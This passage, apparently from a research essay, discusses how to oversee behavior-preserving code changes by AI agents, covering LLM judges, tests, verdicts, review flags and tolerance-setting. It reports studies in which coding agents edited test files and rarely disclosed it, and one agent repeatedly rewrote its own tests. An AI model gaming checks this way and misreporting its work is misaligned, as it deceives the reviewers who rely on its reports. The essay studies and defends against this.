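A model might also judge its own work too kindly, though there is little evidence on this for code changes. *An Agentic Evaluation Framework for AI-Generated Scientific Code in PETSc* (2026) had three models write programs using PETSc, a library for large numerical problems. One of them, GPT-5.2, also scored the quality of all three models' code. It came last, averaging 32.6 points, compared with 39.0 for Claude Opus 4.6 and 38.9 for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

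This rules out only a very large bias. The judge's scores made up a minority of the total, and correctness and speed, which the framework measured by running the programs, counted for more, so GPT-5.2 could have favored itself and still come last. The researchers list judge bias as a limitation. The scores also measure the quality of new code, not whether a change preserved behavior.

The other experiments don't settle the question either. In Ugare and Chandra's test on real patches, Claude models judged code from a Gemini agent, so no model judged its own work. A direct test would have several models each refactor the same programs, use fuzzing to find the faulty versions, and then have every model judge all of them. If a model accepted its own faulty versions more often than other models did, that would be evidence of self-favoring or shared mistakes. To separate the two, researchers could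 tell the judge, truthfully or not, which model wrote the code.

### Judges combined with tests

A language model judge can read a project that spans many files and several languages, including code that won't compile yet, whereas a solver-based tool like Alive2 often reaches no verdict on ordinary programs. If tests run both versions and the behavior differs, that difference is real. Combining the judge with tests can remove some of the errors that each makes alone.

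Testora runs tests first and the model only interprets the results, so it can't report a difference that the tests didn't show. Every report includes a short program that reproduces the problem. In several hundred pull requests from four Python projects, Testora found 19 regressions that the projects' own checks had missed. Pradel reported the 13 that were still present, and developers confirmed 10 of them. Checking a pull request took 12.3 minutes on average and cost $0.003 in model use.

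The model can judge only the differences that the tests expose. In a separate run on 525 pull requests, the generated tests found a difference in 100, but in none of the 160 from Keras, a neural network library. Testora also skips any pull request that changes more than three main source files, which would exclude many of the refactorings that agents now make. Better test generation helps find more differences, but the model then has more to classify. *DiffTestGen* (2026) found behavioral differences in 70 pull requests where the tools it was compared with found none. In a sample of those differences, Testora's classifier labeled most as intended.

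A model can also judge the two versions before they are run. If it concludes that they differ, it should be able to name an input on which they do, and running both versions on that input checks the claim. Ugare and Chandra's template already requires the agent to name a test with different outcomes before it can reject a pair. Running the named input could remove many of the false alarms on the long Java chains, where the models had no way to test the differences they reported.

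An acceptance is harder to check, but you can still use generated tests to look for a counterexample. These tests are most useful where the judge's argument depends on an assumption. In the Django case, the assumption was that "format" returns a padded number. Running the first patch once, on the year 476, would have shown that it doesn't.

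## What should an oversight tool flag, and to whom?

Proofs, error limits, test runs and model judgments provide different kinds of evidence, and somebody has to use them to decide whether to accept or reject a change. Agents now produce more changes than people can read closely, so an oversight tool needs to summarize its checks in a verdict that doesn't overstate them, and direct people to the few details that need their judgment.

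### Four verdicts instead of two

A test suite usually returns "pass" or "fail". With only these two options, a proof for every input and a comparison on five random inputs both count as a pass, and a check that ran out of time has to count as one or the other. Four verdicts would keep such results apart:

- Proved under listed assumptions: the versions match on every permitted input. The tool lists the preconditions, anything the proof leaves out, such as rounding, and the software the proof relies on.
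- Within a derived tolerance: the versions ran on a stated set of inputs, and every difference was within a limit that someone can justify from the calculation or the users' needs. For a ledger, that limit is zero.
- Inconclusive: the tool couldn't decide, and it reports why.
- Different: the tool found a difference beyond the tolerance, and it supplies an input that reproduces the difference.

The tool should label a change "inconclusive" if it has passed only a library's default tolerance, because nobody has shown that the default suits this program. A change labeled "different" isn't necessarily wrong, since someone may have asked for the new behavior.

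A third verdict between pass and fail also lets a reviewer report a doubt without rejecting the patch. *More Effort or a Different Model?* (2026) tested how Claude models review patches that look right but are wrong. In 163 reviews, the model named a specific functional concern but passed the patch anyway, and in 106 it raised no concern. The models may have thought the task didn't require the behavior they were worried about, but a person could have settled that if the concern had changed the verdict. Requiring a reproducible input for a verdict of "different" also seems practical, because 216 of the 232 reviews that rejected a patch already included an input with its output, or a command the model had run.

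The drawback of letting a tool answer "inconclusive" is that it can avoid mistakes by giving that answer to everything. Alive2, for example, reached no verdict on more than three quarters of the function pairs in ordinary programs. A team has to decide in advance what to do with undecided changes. It might block them in a payroll system and let them through in a prototype.

### What to flag

A verdict describes the comparison, but a reviewer also needs to know whether the agent changed the terms of the comparison or whether a small difference has large effects. The table lists eight proposed flags. "Measured" means studies have measured how often the problem occurs or how often tests miss it. None of these studies tested the flags.

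| Flag | Trigger | Who should see it | Main cost | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loosened tolerance or edited test | One change alters both the code and the rule that judges it | Owner of the code | Many test edits are legitimate | Measured |
| Changed decision, error or invalid value | Any such output differs, however small the numerical gap | People who rely on the output | Near ties cause many harmless changes | Measured |
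| Errors that lean one way or cluster | More differences share a direction or a kind of input than chance would explain | Numerical specialist | Some hardware always errs in one direction | Judgment |
| Result close to the limit | The worst output uses, say, 90% of its allowance | The agent, then a specialist | Some correct programs come close | Judgment |
| Changed number format | A stored value or running sum departs from the precision plan | Numerical specialist | The new format is often the purpose of the change | Measured |
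| Behavior nobody compared | No comparison ran the changed code, or the comparison ignored some of its output | The agent, then whoever requested the change | Long lists in poorly tested programs | Measured |
| New precondition | The code or the proof excludes inputs that the reference accepted | Owners of the code that calls it | Some excluded inputs never occur | Judgment, with known cases |
| Drift from the baseline | The total difference from a frozen version uses up most of the error budget | Owner of the code | Somebody has to keep the old version running | Judgment |

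An oversight tool should flag edits to tests, because an edited test can turn any failure into a pass. It should also flag changes to prepared test data, saved outputs, skipped tests and expected results, which *The Verification Horizon* (2026) lists among the things an agent can change to make its work look correct.

Agents rarely volunteer this information. Gomez (2026), in *Can escalation channels redirect reward hacking toward defect disclosure?*, gave eight frontier models nine programming problems with faulty tests, such as tests that rejected valid solutions. The agents edited the test files in 95 runs but disclosed the edit in their final answer in only 3. A reviewer who relied on those answers would have missed nearly all the edits, but a tool can find every one by comparing the test files before and after each run.

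Gomez also gave some agents a way to report a faulty test to an independent authority, along with a written policy against editing tests and hardcoding answers. Together these reduced the share of runs with either kind of cheating from 23.6% to 5.3%, and the agents solved about as many problems as before. Agents should therefore have a way to report bad tests. Flagging test edits is still necessary, because 15 of the 19 remaining cases involved them.

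The problem may be smaller in everyday work, where most tests are sound. *Testing with Coding Agents* (2026) compared 114,134 accepted pull requests in 391 Java projects. Those written with an agent's help modified and deleted existing tests less often than those of the same size written by people alone, so it makes sense to flag people's changes too. According to *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents* (2026), rule-breaking on coding benchmarks generally increased from one model release to the next, but fell with GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1.

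Many flagged edits will be harmless. For instance, an agent that renames a function must also rename it in the tests. The tool can first run the old tests on the new code with only the names updated. If they pass, the edit needs less attention. Tests that the agent wrote itself are harder to check because no trusted version exists. Zilberfeld (2026), in *AI Coding Agent Says the Test Was Wrong. Is It Right?*, reports that an agent declared its tests wrong and rewrote them seven times in a single build. He found out only because he later had Claude search the logs.

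The size of a numerical difference is a poor guide to whether it changes a decision. Wang and colleagues describe a kernel that passed the usual tolerance test but made an image classifier label a sea lion as a weasel. In their study, flagging every replacement that changed any decision would have flagged 55% of them, while flagging only those that changed more than 1% of the outputs would have flagged 22%. A team can choose such a threshold for near ties, but the tool should always flag a new error message or NaN.

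Errors that lean one way matter because they add up instead of cancelling. If errors were independent and equally likely to be positive or negative, then in about 99.7% of comparisons, between 453 and 547 of 1,000 differences would be positive. A count of 700 would suggest a cause other than ordinary rounding, such as cutting off digits. Clusters of large differences can be just as informative. If they all lie along one edge of a simulation's grid, the code that handles the edge is probably wrong. Neighbouring errors often share a cause even in correct programs, so the tool should first measure how two correct versions differ.

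A passing result close to the limit may be a sign of a fault that would exceed the limit on other inputs. Shi measures how close a result is by dividing each output's error by its allowance and taking the largest ratio. If correct versions normally use 30% of the allowance and the new one uses 95%, something has changed even though the new one passes. The tool can then try harsher inputs of the same kind, and involve a person only if the result is still unclear.

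The tool should flag number formats separately because the KernelBench test missed most planted precision faults. It has to distinguish those faults from harmless reordering. Splitting a long sum into parts is harmless in itself, but a kernel that stores the partial sums in a low-precision format rounds more often, and the precision plan has to allow for the extra rounding.

Agents' code changes often leave some behavior uncompared. In *Test Coverage Analysis of Agentic Pull Requests* (Moran, 2026), only about half of the pull requests that changed code also changed tests. Even when agents did write tests, these covered more of the changed code than existing tests in only 36% of Java and 23% of Python pull requests. Some tests also replace real components with stand-ins called mocks. *Are Coding Agents Generating Over-Mocked Tests?* (2026) found new mocks in 36% of agents' test commits and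 26% of other test commits. A comparison can also be incomplete. The vLLM test with a tolerance of 0.5 checked only one of the kernel's output heads and one channel, so tightening the tolerance alone would not have checked the rest.

New preconditions are easy to overlook because the changed code may work correctly on every input it still accepts. The one-gigabyte limit in the lean-zip proof is an example. In ordinary code, the tool can look for new preconditions by running the candidate on inputs that the reference accepts and checking whether it rejects any.

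### How many flags are real?

Suppose agents make 1,000 changes, 50 of which alter behavior. A checker catches 90% of those 50 and wrongly flags 5% of the other 950. It raises 45 correct flags and about 48 false ones, so slightly more than half of its flags are false. The five behavior-altering changes it misses are among the roughly 907 changes it doesn't flag.

Half the flags are false, even though the checker is right about 95% of the harmless changes, because harmless changes far outnumber those that alter behavior. If the false alarm rate falls from 5% to 1%, the checker raises only 9 or 10 false flags, and 45 of about 55 flags are real, but it still misses the same five changes that alter behavior.

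Developers may stop reading warnings if too many are false. *Tricorder* (Sadowski, van Gogh and colleagues, 2015) describes how Google handled this in a system that showed automatic program analysis results during code review. Google counted a warning as an "effective false positive" whenever the developer chose not to act on it, even if it was technically correct. It allowed fewer than 10% of warnings at code review to be effective false positives, and essentially none for checks that could stop a program from building. To meet the 10% limit, the checker in the example could wrongly flag only about 0.5% of the harmless changes, even if developers acted on every correct flag.

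Google could disable an analyzer that annoyed developers. It also removed severity ratings and tried to show only results that mattered. The wording of warnings mattered too, since 75% of the bug reports developers filed against one analyzer came from misunderstanding its message. Better wording or links to documentation fixed these misunderstandings.

OpenAI made a similar choice for the AI reviewer it trained for Codex. In *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025), the team describes accepting that the reviewer would miss somewhat more bugs in exchange for fewer false alarms, because people bypass a noisy tool. They want comments with a high value of:

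P(correct) × cost saved − cost of checking − P(incorrect) × cost of a false alarm

Suppose checking a flag takes 10 minutes, and a false alarm wastes another 5 minutes in lost concentration. A flag for a fault that would later take two hours to repair is worth checking if it has more than a 12% chance of being correct. If the repair would take 20 minutes, the chance has to be above 60%. About 49% of the flags in the example above are real, so they would be worth checking in the first case but not the second. The threshold for flagging should therefore depend on how much harm the code could do.

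Developers changed their code in response to 52.7% of the OpenAI reviewer's comments. By Google's definition, the other 47.3% were effective false positives, nearly five times the limit for Tricorder. A lower success rate is justified, though, because the AI reviewer looks for serious errors across a whole project, while many of Tricorder's analyzers looked for narrow patterns. The reviewer commented on 36% of the pull requests that Codex had written on its own. Trębacz and colleagues warn that teams could start treating a review without comments as a guarantee of safety, which in the example would mean forgetting the five changes that slipped through.

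### What happens to reviewers' attention

Reviewers have less attention to spare than they used to. For *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*, Newman, Bird and colleagues (2026) interviewed 24 developers at a large software company and surveyed 2,590. Of those asked how things had changed since AI-assisted coding began, 47% said they more often reviewed less thoroughly than they wanted to, while 19% said this happened less often. More than half (56%) said review left them more mentally drained than before. Subtly incorrect code was also a concern, with 40% saying it had become more common and 26% saying it had become less common.

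Most respondents thought AI tools had made their own reviewing better and faster. But those who used AI for review reported slightly more difficulty keeping up with the volume than those who didn't, perhaps because overloaded people are more likely to turn to AI. Sixty percent saw overly large changes more often, although *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) notes that studies disagree on whether AI-written pull requests are larger than others.

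Records of reviews also suggest that scrutiny has declined. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found that by June 2026, human reviewers' comments per thousand lines of AI-assisted code had fallen to 36% of the rate for all code in early 2024. The rate for other code had fallen to 46% of that baseline, so AI assistance can't be the whole explanation. Reviewers may also have commented less because the code was better.

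An oversight tool can help by pointing reviewers to the riskiest parts of a change, but current tools don't do this reliably. *From Code Review to Code Critique* (Maddila, Rashik et al., 2026) compares AI and human review comments at Meta. Of the human comments, 44% were about correctness and 19% about security, compared with 26% and 2% of the AI comments. A much larger share of the AI comments were about style and best practices. Meta's newer system shows only the few regions of code it ranks as most risky. In about 10% of the faulty changes, at least one of its top five findings was on a known defect, compared with 3% for the older system. At that rate, reviewers can't safely skip the code it doesn't flag.

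How a tool presents a flag affects what people do with it. *Go Home Copilot, You're Drunk* (Cynthia, Widyasari et al., 2026) analyzed 54,713 AI review comments in 341 open-source Python projects. Developers or agents had marked about 71% as resolved, which doesn't prove that anyone changed the code. The best predictor of resolution was whether the comment included a suggested edit, while long and complex comments were resolved less often. In 470 discussions of unresolved comments, the most common explanations were that the suggestion was wrong or that the developer had made the choice deliberately. A flag should therefore be short, include an input that reproduces the difference, and let the reviewer mark the difference as intended so that the tool doesn't flag it again.

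Newman and colleagues recommend that authors work through AI review before they ask for human review. Similarly, an agent can deal with many flags before a human reviews the change, for example by adding comparisons for code that nobody had compared. It should not be able to dismiss flags about its own tests, tolerances or preconditions, because it could then clear a failure without fixing the code.

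### Who may set the tolerance?

How large an error is acceptable depends on how much harm it would do, so someone responsible for that harm has to set the limit. There are at least three views on how much of the work this person should do.

One option is for the code's owner to approve every loosening. The owner knows what users rely on and can understand the decision without reading the rest of the change. The decision also comes up rarely. Shi detected an average of about 11 loosenings per kernel library over the libraries' complete histories. The main objection is that approval can become a formality. All of those loosenings ended up in the libraries, even the ones that are hard to defend, and an interviewee in Newman and colleagues' study said that many people "just rubber stamp" pull requests. An approval is more meaningful if the request includes the old limit, the new limit, a derivation,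 and an example of an output that only the new limit would accept.

Another view is that people should agree on a specification before the agent writes any code, and that checking the code against it can then replace line-by-line review. Abenhaïm (2026), in *Specification-first convergence with an AI coding agent*, tried this on a programming tool with 717,725 lines of code. Closing a panel in the tool stopped the AI request running in it. He wanted the request to keep running, and the panel to show its live output when the user reopened it.

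The agent, running GPT-5.6 Sol, worked in five phases:

1. It discussed the request with Abenhaïm, who confirmed the scope.
2. It wrote a specification, which he skimmed.
3. In 14 separate sessions, it compared the specification with the existing code and made about 85 corrections. The number of files it expected to change grew from 110 to 160. The final specification had 55 pages.
4. It wrote the code, and fixed compilation and test errors in another session.
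5. In 17 more sessions, it compared the new code with the frozen specification and made 116 corrections. Abenhaïm stopped after two sessions in a row had found nothing.

The work took three days, cost $2,430 in model use and changed 189 files. No person reviewed the code. The existing tests still passed, and Abenhaïm saw no bugs the first time he ran the program or in about thirty later sessions.

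The best argument for this approach is that the agent can't change the target after seeing how its code behaves. Correcting a paragraph is also easier than correcting code spread over many files. For a refactoring, the specification could state which outputs matter and how much each may change before the agent has any results.

The main objection is that whoever writes the specification makes the decisions. Abenhaïm's request didn't specify the order in which a reopened panel should be set up, replay old output and show new output, so the agent chose one. When a reader asked Abenhaïm on the Hugging Face page for *Specification-first convergence with an AI coding agent* how he knew the agent's choices were right, he answered, "I don't." If an agent writes a tolerance into a 55-page document that a person only skims, the agent has in effect set the tolerance.

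The evidence that the program works is also limited. Thirty clean sessions are compatible with a bug in almost 10% of similar sessions, even if the sessions are independent. Two empty checks are weak evidence too, because the number of corrections didn't fall steadily. Three sessions in a row made 4 corrections each, and the next made 10. The same model did all the checking, so it may have repeatedly missed the same faults. Abenhaïm's company distributes the agent, and he acknowledges that this was a single case with no comparison.

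A third view is that routine changes in low-risk classes should pass automatically. *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Adams, Banga and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that has reviewed more than 535,000 changes and accepted more than 331,000. Fixed, rule-based transformations can pass once people have approved the transformation. For AI-written changes, most parts of the company also use a model that predicts the risk of a production failure. Standing instructions to an agent, such as "remove unused code", need a clean 60-day record. Their changes must normally be among the safest 20%, or the safest 50% if the instructions are on an approved list. A language model then reads each change. The system excludes code that affects financial reporting, and each part of the company can set its own thresholds.

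At best, this lets people concentrate on the changes that need human review. Changes that went through the system were later undone a third as often as other changes and caused production failures a fiftieth as often. These comparisons don't show that automatic review is safer, because the system selects low-risk changes. In another Meta trial, developers could approve some of their own changes with AI support. Maddila and colleagues found that 0.33% of these changes were undone, compared with 0.17% of standard changes. They had not traced any defects to the self-approved changes.

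The main objection to using risk classes for refactoring is that Meta's system uses a language model's judgment as evidence of what a behavior check is supposed to establish. One of the system's signs of a safe change is "refactoring without behavioral change", and the model decides whether a change qualifies. Production failures are also an incomplete measure of harm, because a result that drifts by 1% may never cause one.

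Risk classes are easier to defend if a person defines them based on how well the code has been checked. In *Brownfield Agentic Engineering*, Osmani (2026) suggests dividing old code into three zones. Agents can work freely in green zones, which have good tests and are well isolated from other code. In yellow zones, someone first has to write characterization tests. In red zones, such as billing and permissions, a person works with the agent at every step. A yellow zone can turn green only once those tests exist and the owner has reviewed the agent's first changes there. Similarly, an agent could work freely within an approved tolerance in a green zone, but a request to loosen the tolerance would go to the owner in every zone.
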